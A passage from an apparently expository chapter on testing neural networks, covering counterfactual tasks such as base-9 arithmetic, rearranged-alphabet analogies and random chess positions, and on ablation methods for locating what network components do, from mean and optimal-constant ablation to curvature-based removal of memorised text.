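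| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time but got only 38.6% of the sums right, so misunderstanding the base can't explain most of its errors.

Addition was one of eleven tasks. The next table shows GPT-4's step-by-step results on six others, again in percent.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule: right | Altered rule: right | Comprehension check |
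|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a program outputs | Items in a list are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | East and west are swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
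| Complete a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must show the same number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Name a note in a famous melody | The melody is in an unusual key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is hardly better than guessing. The remaining four tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb in sentences with a changed word order, working out chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles, and writing code to draw objects upside down or rotated. For the drawings, the check was a line at the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom when the picture is flipped. Sometimes GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left the house or penguin upright.

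The comprehension check matters most when a model fails it. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, did even worse than GPT-4 when lists were numbered from 1, correctly predicting the output of only 10.6% of the programs. It also passed only 25.9% of the comprehension checks, compared with 94.1% under the usual numbering, so its low score may mainly reflect a failure to understand the new rule, rather than the problem GPT-4 had.

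### Common rules and worked examples

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear more often in text. The room task shows the same pattern. Swapping north and south lowered accuracy only to 71%, while swapping east and west lowered it to 23%. Wu and colleagues used the convention of most image software as their default, with vertical coordinates increasing downwards. Swapping north and south turns this into the convention of many graph-plotting programs, which a model will also have seen. Altered rules are therefore unusual to different degrees, and a model's score on one depends partly on how unusual it is.

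With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 8 reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. In bases 9, 11 and 16, accuracy was still 11 to 13 points lower than in base 10, and the gains from adding examples were levelling off. A single example lowered accuracy in the two bases that need letters as extra digits, from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16.

Wu and colleagues also tested longer sums. From two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They interpret the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, since a memorised answer doesn't get harder to recall as the sum gets longer. This is weak evidence, however, because a model that starts near 100% will fall more slowly anyway. If a model had a fixed chance of getting each column right, its accuracy on four digits would be the square of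 its accuracy on two. In base 9 that would be 0.386 × 0.386, or 14.9%, close to the observed 14.6%.

A model that relies on habit isn't necessarily reciting stored answers. Two four-digit numbers can be added in about 81 million ways, far too many for the training text to have included them all. GPT-4's 83.4% accuracy on these sums in base 10 probably came from a procedure, though perhaps one that works properly only in that base. The section "Building a simpler case" covers how networks carry out addition internally.

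### What the size of the gap can hide

The gap in performance between the familiar and altered tasks overstates a model's reliance on habit if the altered task is harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Naming a note in an unusual key may take two steps, if the model first recalls the melody in its usual key and then shifts it. Wu and colleagues note that musicians often do this too, but a model that has to go through the usual key is arguably showing a form of the reliance they were looking for.

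The gap can also be too small. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the altered rules appeared in the training text, so a model may have been trained on them too. A model may also be able to undo some changes. Suppose a model has memorised a complicated argument about dogs, and the test replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises absurd. The model could put "dogs" back and recall the answer. This may be one reason the logic task had such a small gap. Numbering lists from 1 is harder to undo, because subtracting 1 from every index in a program also changes dictionary lookups, where the keys have nothing to do with position.

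Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were short of time, though not if they could think it over and correct themselves. In logic, people have long been known to be more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models show the same bias (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). So a drop in performance under absurd premises doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person who can reason.

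A model whose score drops may still have learned something general. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is far above chance, and models that did better on a usual task also tended to do better on its altered version. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

### Analogies in a rearranged alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell which ability an altered rule tests. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and must change a new string in the same way. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems, including some of this type, at least as well as people.

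Such problems are common in psychology, so a model might have learned them from text. Researchers can make them unfamiliar by rearranging the alphabet. Suppose that *e* and *m* trade places, and the prompt lists the new order:

*a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p …*

Now *a b c d* becomes *a b c m*, because *m* comes after *d*. The right answer for *i j k l* is *i j k e*, and the habitual answer is *i j k m*.

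Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and several GPT models analogy problems in rearranged alphabets and in made-up alphabets of symbols. People remained highly accurate, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. They also checked that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new order. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people bring to these problems.

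Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied the same year in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argued that the new problems also require counting, because the solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at counting. A version of GPT-4 that could count by writing and running programs solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

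Independent results support the premise about counting. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. A model doesn't need to count in the ordinary alphabet if it has memorised which letters follow which. It could therefore have a general ability to see analogies and still fail when the alphabet changes, because it then has to count instead of relying on the memorised order.

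The reply is not decisive, though, because a model that runs programs is a different system from the one that failed, and writing a program might help with more than counting. A narrower test would allow no code and print each letter's position beside it, so that the model could read the positions instead of counting. If accuracy recovered, counting was probably the problem. Naming the next letter is a good check of whether a model understands the order of the alphabet, but it doesn't test everything a solver has to do with that order.

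### Probable and improbable answers

Counting 29 items and counting 30 items involve the same rule and method, and the lists are nearly the same length, but the number 30 is much more common in text. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word, so they may favour a probable answer even when the task has only one correct answer.

Ciphers are convenient for testing this. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The method is the same whether the result is a normal sentence or a string of unrelated words. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

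If the new rule happens to make the right answers less probable as text, accuracy may drop for that reason alone. A careful comparison therefore uses answers that are equally probable as text under both rules.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested both effects on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

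Unusual rules had a much smaller effect. The researchers compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first or the second letter of each word. Earlier models did far better on the common version of at least some tasks, but o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% and 99.9% on acronyms.

Scores this close to 100% leave no room for a gap to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder and found a gap in both. When all the words to be sorted began with *i*, so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When the ciphers had less probable answers, it did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12.

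OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it contained. The model used far more tokens for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although its accuracy was practically the same. The same was true of the ciphers. For the other three tasks, it used about the same number for both versions. Counting reasoning tokens can thus reveal a difference in difficulty that accuracy does not show.

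### Altered arithmetic in 2025

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates new problems in altered arithmetic for every test, so that a model can't have memorised them. The program takes simple calculations from a well-known set of school problems and applies one of nine changes. For example, a plus sign may mean multiplication, every result may have 5 added to it, or the digits of all the numbers may be reversed. The test can include the rule, examples of it, or both. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in percent.

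| | No examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated | 19.8 | 87.2 |
| Rule stated | 83.7 | 96.4 |

With neither the rule nor examples, GPT-5 still scored 19.8%, because the usual answer remains correct in about a fifth of the problems under the altered rule. If we assume that GPT-5 got all of those right when given the rule, it solved about 80% of the others from the rule alone. It would presumably get nearly all of the original calculations right under the usual rules, so the altered rule still lowered its accuracy, though far less than base 9 lowered GPT-4's. With both the rule and 512 examples, the drop nearly disappeared.

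Part of the remaining gap may come from the wording of the hints. In one hint, the digits 1 and 7 "were exchanged", which turns 10 × 3 into 70 × 3, or 210. It is unclear from the hint alone whether the digits in the answer should be exchanged too, giving 270. The rule's definition requires this second exchange, and a note that often accompanies the hint mentions it, but an illustration in the paper gives 210. Examples can settle such questions, which may be partly why they helped GPT-5. A comprehension check for each rule would show how often a model misread it.

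O'Brien and colleagues divide wrong answers into those that are right in ordinary arithmetic and those that are wrong under both sets of rules. Like the bias rate for five-legged dogs, this division helps separate habit from other failures. When the rule wasn't stated, Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, generally returned to ordinary arithmetic less often as it received more examples. It gave more answers that were wrong under both sets of rules, perhaps because it was applying the new rule incorrectly. When the rule exchanged or reversed digits, the model often fell back on ordinary arithmetic even after 512 examples.

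More training in ordinary mathematics may strengthen a model's habit of applying the ordinary rules. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, while a version with extra training in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what ordinary arithmetic alone would score. The extra training might also have made the model worse at learning from examples of any kind, which a test outside arithmetic could show.

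### Chess positions nobody has played

A related test keeps the rules but makes the situation unfamiliar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known positions that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side. The rest had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random, excluding impossible positions. The table gives the percentage of moves that were illegal, with each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

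| | Well-known | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

A bishop moves the same way in all 1,500 positions, so a model that had fully learned the rules shouldn't break them more often on a strange board. Pleiss and colleagues consider the increase in illegal moves on strange boards their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise.

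Claude's rate of illegal moves may overstate how often it broke the rules, because the researchers counted answers in faulty notation as illegal moves. Illegal moves averaged 30.4% of Claude's answers over the three sets, and 14.4% of its answers had faulty notation, so nearly half of the illegal moves may have been notation errors. The researchers report that the main finding holds when they read the moves in a different notation. Gemini gave faulty notation in only 0.47% of its answers.

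The sets may also differ in difficulty. Scattering the pieces probably puts the player to move in check more often, and most moves are illegal in check. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their sets differ in more than familiarity, and suggest comparing positions with the same pieces and the same number of legal moves. That would make the test much more convincing.

Longer reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's play. The researchers used a strong chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in points worth a hundredth of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000 points. Moderate rather than minimal reasoning cut the average loss from about 51 to 12 points in well-known positions and from about 846 to 299 in randomly placed ones. They emphasise that the loss in random positions went from 16 to 25 times the loss in well-known ones, but the difference between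 the two losses shrank from about 795 points to 287. As with the camera-trap pictures, whether the gap grew or shrank depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. GPT-5 used on average about 3,400 tokens for a well-known position and 17,000 for a random one.

None of these results shows how accurate a model released in 2026 is on the eleven original tasks. The chess test used low reasoning settings, so it is also poor evidence of what the same models can do when they reason at length. Good performance in base 9 today would be hard to interpret, because the tasks have been public since 2023 and newer models may have trained on them.

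### "What if" questions

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, explain why these require another ability. They give models short programs with a hidden number in them. Here is an example based on one of theirs, with an input *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8:

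- If *x* is above 15 and *r* is below 5, the output is *x + r*.
- If *x* is above 15 and *r* is 5 or more, the output is *r × x*.
- Otherwise, the output is *r − x*.

Suppose the output was 24 when *x* was 20, and the solver has to work out what it would have been if *x* had been 10. The solver first has to infer *r*. Multiplying 20 by a whole number can't give 24, so the program must have added, and *r* is 4. The solver then changes *x* to 10, keeps *r* at 4, and calculates 4 − 10 = −6.

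A sum in base 9 doesn't require the model to infer a hidden fact, because the prompt includes all the necessary information. Vashishtha and colleagues compared problems with and without this inference by writing a second version of each problem that included the hidden number. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when leading models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, had to infer the number. A model could be good at following altered rules but bad at inferring hidden facts, or the other way round.

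Some collections mix the two kinds of test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the sums in different bases with "what if" questions about everyday events and pictures. One of its tables gives GPT-5 a score of 88.2 for arithmetic, but this is not comparable with GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 because it measures how well GPT-5 identified the variable that the question changes.

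Open questions about history or technology are even further from altered arithmetic. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so a language model, GPT-5.4, scored the explanations on their causal links and their coverage of the relevant points. GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company as the judge, got the highest score, 64.62%. A low score could mean that an explanation left out a mechanism or drifted from the premise, but it doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The questions also have no ordinary versions to compare the scores with.

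## Removing parts of the trained network

Unusual inputs can show that a model relies on a habit, but not which parts of the network the habit depends on. Someone with access to the inside of the model can investigate this by running it on ordinary inputs with one part disabled:

1. Choose a component, a set of inputs and a **loss**, which is a number that gets larger as the output gets worse.
2. Run the intact model on every input and record the loss.
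3. Run the model on the same inputs again, but replace the component's activation with another value.
4. Subtract the average loss in step 2 from the average loss in step 3.

*effect of a component = average loss with the component replaced − average loss of the intact model*

If the loss compares the output with the right answer, the effect is negative when the component was making the model's answers worse overall. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead compare the output with the intact model's output. The second term is then zero, and the effect measures any change in behaviour, even from a wrong answer to a right one.

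### What goes in the component's place

Later layers need a value from every component, so a researcher can't simply leave a gap. There are five common replacements:

| Replacement | Value that goes in | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | The component's average activation over the chosen inputs | Its usual level |
| Resampling | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | A realistic value, but for the wrong input |
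| Paired input | Its activation on a version of the input that differs in one chosen respect | Whatever the two versions have in common |
| Optimal constant | The one value that gives the lowest average loss | The level that suits the rest of the network best |

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a component outputs 4.9 for half of the inputs and 5.1 for the other half, and the model adds this to a number *x* from the rest of the network. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output, so *x* cancels.

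- With zero, the output is off by 4.9 or 5.1, and the average loss is (24.01 + 26.01) ÷ 2 = 25.01.
- With the mean, which is 5, the output is always off by 0.1, and the loss is 0.01.
- With resampling, the other input has the same value half of the time, which costs nothing. Otherwise the output is off by 0.2, which costs 0.04. The average is 0.02.

The optimal constant here is also 5. Using a paired input raises the loss by 0.04 if the change always switches the component to its other value, and leaves the loss unchanged if it never does.

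Zero ablation makes this component look 2,501 times as important as mean ablation does. For any constant replacement in this example,

*average loss = variance of the component + (its mean − the constant)²*

The component adds about 5 to every output, and it also raises or lowers the output by 0.1 depending on the input. Its variance is 0.01, and replacing it with zero adds 5², or 25, to the squared error. The model depends on the 5, but a constant could supply it, and only the small adjustment carries information about the input. Resampling gives a squared error of twice the variance because it replaces the missing information with wrong information, which is worse than leaving it out.

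Whether a component's activation is constant depends on the chosen inputs. If all the test sentences are in English, a component that encodes the language has nearly the same activation every time. Replacing that activation with its mean preserves nearly all of the component's contribution, so the component looks unimportant. It might look essential in a test that mixed English and French.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean doesn't always do less damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zero did significantly less damage than the mean in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Many neurons in these networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, so zero is a normal value for them. An invented example shows how the mean can do more damage. Suppose a filter outputs 10 for the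 one picture in ten that shows a leopard and 0 for the rest, and the network answers "leopard" whenever the filter's output is above 0.5. Setting the filter to zero makes the answer wrong for 10% of the pictures. The mean is 1, a value the filter never produces, and using it makes the network answer "leopard" every time, which is wrong for 90%. Resampling, which uses the filter's output on a randomly chosen picture, is wrong for 18%.

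### How far the usual replacements overstate importance

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can raise the loss. Deletion removes information the model needed, while **spoofing** gives the rest of the network false information, as the mean did by indicating a leopard in every picture. A measure of importance should reflect only deletion. Li and Janson therefore use the optimal constant, which they find by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to lower the loss, keeping the network's weights fixed.

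No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Any extra loss from replacing with zero or the mean, or from resampling, must therefore come from spoofing.

They measured this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. Compared with the optimal constant, zero therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important, resampling about six times and the mean about three times.

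The ranking of heads by importance depended less on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from paired inputs, in which they replaced the names with other names. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. Someone who only wants to know which heads matter most can therefore often use the mean, but shouldn't take the size of the effect literally.

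Even the optimal constant may pass slightly misleading information to the rest of the network. The constant is also tuned to one task. All the sentences about John and Mary call for a name, so a constant could replace the output of a component that only signals "a name comes next", and the component would look unimportant.

### Neurons that respond to one class

An obvious way to look for the parts of a network that recognise leopards is to find neurons that respond more strongly to leopards than to anything else. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more than others. For each neuron, or each filter in a convolutional network, they found the class with the highest average activation and calculated

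*selectivity = (average for that class − average for all other classes) ÷ (sum of these two averages)*

A filter that averages 9 for leopards and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set neurons and filters to zero one at a time and measured the loss. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relation to importance, with a correlation of 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relation. In an ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than others. They concluded that explaining networks by studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, and suggested that selectivity might even be harmful.

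They measured the loss over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured each class separately. One of their networks, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, had a filter that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. If every class has the same number of test pictures, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 23 ÷ 365, or about 0.06 points.

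For more than half the filters in the same layer, removing just that one filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective filter reduced overall accuracy less, in line with the earlier study, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Meyes and colleagues got a similar result in their digit network, where some neurons mattered for most digits, some for particular digits and some for none.

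The classes that lost the most accuracy generally contained what the filter responded to, and the gains in other classes were slight. This suggests the losses were more than the few chance drops expected among 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues also searched for the filters whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing the top ten lowered that accuracy by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen filters made a negligible difference.

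These results show that the filter helps the network to recognise bedrooms, but not that it detects beds. The filter's name comes from the pictures that activate it most, and it might respond to pillows or bedspreads instead. Editing the bed out of a picture of a bedroom, and then editing out only the pillows, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Ablation also can't show whether a network benefits from learning selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this point and describes an alternative by Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises their follow-up work, in which reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in the pictures, and increasing it made them more robust to changes designed to fool them. Selectivity therefore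 seems to have both benefits and drawbacks.

### Attention heads that a model can do without

Transformers can lose many of their attention heads with little effect. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of heads to zero in an English-to-French translation model and a version of BERT trained to judge sentence pairs. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact translation model scored 36.05. In the part that reads the English sentence, only eight of the 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. The largest change was about half a point.

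Replacing a component's output with zero usually exaggerates its importance, so this choice of replacement probably doesn't explain why so many heads seemed unimportant. But removing heads one at a time doesn't show how many the model can lose at once, so Michel and colleagues next removed them cumulatively, starting with the least important. The translator could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

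To decide on the order, they multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it is removed. They then calculated how steeply the loss responds to a slight change in ξ:

*importance of a head = average over inputs of |slope of the loss with respect to ξ|*

The absolute value keeps helpful and harmful effects from cancelling out. One forward and one backward pass per input give the slopes for all heads at once. This was faster than removing each head in turn, and it produced a better order.

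Removing a head may have little effect for several reasons. The head may do nothing useful, another head may do the same job, or later components may make up for the loss during the same run (see "Reading a null or surprising result"). The test sentences may also rarely need what the head does. A head that handled only direct questions would look useless in a test that contained none. Michel and colleagues repeated the single removals on a second collection of texts for each model. The effects on the two collections were correlated at above 0.5 but were far from identical.

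### A few weights that ruin a language model

At the opposite extreme, Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single weight out of billions can make a language model collapse. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models with the weights Yu and colleagues had identified. Their measures included perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. **Perplexity** is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 13 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens.

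| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text but still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, so Subramanian and colleagues would have missed most of the collapse if they had measured only accuracy. They point out that choosing the most probable of four answers is much easier than producing text, so a model can often still do it after severe damage.

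They also tried five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. But they may have removed the wrong weights from those models, because they selected them by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause extreme activations.

If removing a weight ruins all of the model's abilities, the removal fails Newell's condition of graceful degradation. It therefore tells us very little about what the weight does, because the damage isn't specific to grammar, facts or any other ability.

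In OLMo-1B, nine weights caused the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, and they cite earlier work in which such extreme activations stayed the same whatever the input. The weights may therefore supply a large constant that the rest of the network needs, like the 5 in the worked example, rather than information about the text. Replacing the extreme activation with its mean would test this. If the model recovered, it needed the constant, and we could not infer anything about stored knowledge from the collapse.

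A weight whose removal badly damages a model isn't necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once.

### Removing the directions that few texts use

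Morcos and colleagues also used ablation to compare memorising with generalising. They trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. As they silenced more neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy under ablation than the five that did worst. These comparisons are between whole networks, so they don't show where a network stores what it has memorised.

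In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find and remove memorised material in a model's weights. They removed directions, which are patterns of change across many weights at once, rather than single weights. The **curvature** of the loss in a direction measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move that way from their trained values. A direction that helps a model recite one poem strongly affects the loss on that poem but barely affects the average loss over millions of texts, so its average curvature is low. Average curvature is high for directions that the model uses on nearly every text. Removing low-curvature directions should therefore damage recitation more than widely used abilities.

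Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so the researchers approximated it for each of the weight matrices they edited:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. Record the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss would respond to small changes there.
2. Find the main directions among the inputs, with strengths μ_1, μ_2 and so on, and among the gradients, with strengths λ_1, λ_2 and so on.
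3. Treat every pair of a gradient direction *i* and an input direction *j* as one direction in the matrix, with a curvature of λ_i × μ_j.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the matrix's coefficients for the other pairs to zero.

For example, if the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60% of the total, only the first pair has to stay.

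The researchers used this 60% threshold on MLP matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with openly available training text. After the edit, the share of memorized passages that the model could continue word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general. The next table shows how much of its original score the model kept on various kinds of task.

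| Task | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edited model best retained facts that appear often in text. It named countries' largest cities about as accurately as before, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. In one arithmetic problem about sheep, its reasoning matched the original model's word for word until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

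The ablation shows that arithmetic depends on rarely used directions. These may contain memorised sums, but Merullo and colleagues don't claim that they do. Exact calculation may depend on a general method that is precise but used in few texts, which would also have low average curvature.

The good results for logic also need some caution. One logic task is to decide whether expressions such as "False or not (True) and False" are true or false, so a model that only guessed would get about half of them right. In one of the paper's examples, the edited model corrects the original's answer to this expression. But it repeats the original's mistake that "False or not (True)" is true, and reaches the right answer only because it then uses "and" where the original used "or". The contrast between the two kinds of factual question is more convincing, because the edit mostly spared the model's ability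 to find an answer in a text but damaged its ability to recall one.

Curvature may not be the best way to choose what to remove. The researchers also tried a standard method that sorts the directions in a matrix by size, without using any data. In the 7B model, this method did about as well, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the standard method.

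An image classifier provided a cleaner test because the researchers had given random labels to 10% of its training pictures. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of these pictures. Removing low-curvature directions from two layers lowered this to 3.5% and raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled pictures, but memorised labels had been overriding what it had learned. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorised material back, so the edit may not be permanent.

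### Predicting the effect of many removals

Measuring every possible combination of removals is out of the question, because even 100 components have about 10^30 subsets. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measure a random sample of combinations and use it to predict the rest. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), gives every component a score *w* for a particular input:

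*predicted output = b + sum of the scores of the components still working*

For an image classifier, the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the answer is correct. Suppose *b* is 1 and three components have scores of 2, 0.5 and −1. The predicted output is 2.5 for the intact network, 0.5 without the first component, and 1.5 without the first and third.

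To find the scores for one picture, Shah and colleagues:

1. set a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero and record the output;
2. repeat this many thousands of times with different random selections;
3. use linear regression to find the *b* and scores that best fit the results.

For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, COAR used 100,000 random removals per picture. When a new random 5% of the filters were removed, the correlation between its predictions and the actual outputs averaged 0.65. Removing each filter alone and adding up the separate effects gave a correlation of 0.34. One likely reason for the difference is that a filter's effect depends on which others are missing, and COAR measures it while many others are missing too. A correlation of 0.65 still accounts for only about 42% of the variation, so a simple sum leaves out a good deal of how the filters work together.

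Researchers can also use the scores to choose which components to remove to change a particular behaviour. Removing eight filters from the ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures on which models trained in the ordinary way do poorly on some groups of pictures. Removing 210 filters from another network raised its accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83%.

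Shah and colleagues also tested COAR on a shortcut they had planted. They added a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result. It correctly classified 89% of ordinary test pictures but only 37% of those with the square, because the square led it to answer "aeroplane". Using ten pairs of pictures with and without the square, they looked for the filters whose scores differed most consistently between the two versions. Removing 25 of these filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84%.

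They caution that "ablation is not removal", because setting a filter to zero gives later layers unusual activations. The scores predict the effect of setting filters to zero, so replacing their output with something else may require new scores. The result also doesn't prove that the 25 filters detect blue squares, because some may only pass on what others have detected, or contribute to the answer "aeroplane" in general. The network hardly needs them for ordinary pictures, since setting them to zero lowered accuracy on those by only one percentage point, to 88%.

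## Erasing or swapping information inside the network

A filter or attention head usually carries several kinds of information, so removing it removes all of them. To study one kind, a researcher can instead erase only that information from the activations, or swap it for the corresponding information from another input.

### Erasing what a probe can read

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the products. Its weights define a **direction**, and the sum measures how far the activation extends along it. Erasing the direction means subtracting that much of it from the activation. For example, the activation (5, 5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The same probe outputs 0 for any activation after the direction is erased from it.

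Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this to test whether BERT relies on grammatical information when it predicts words:

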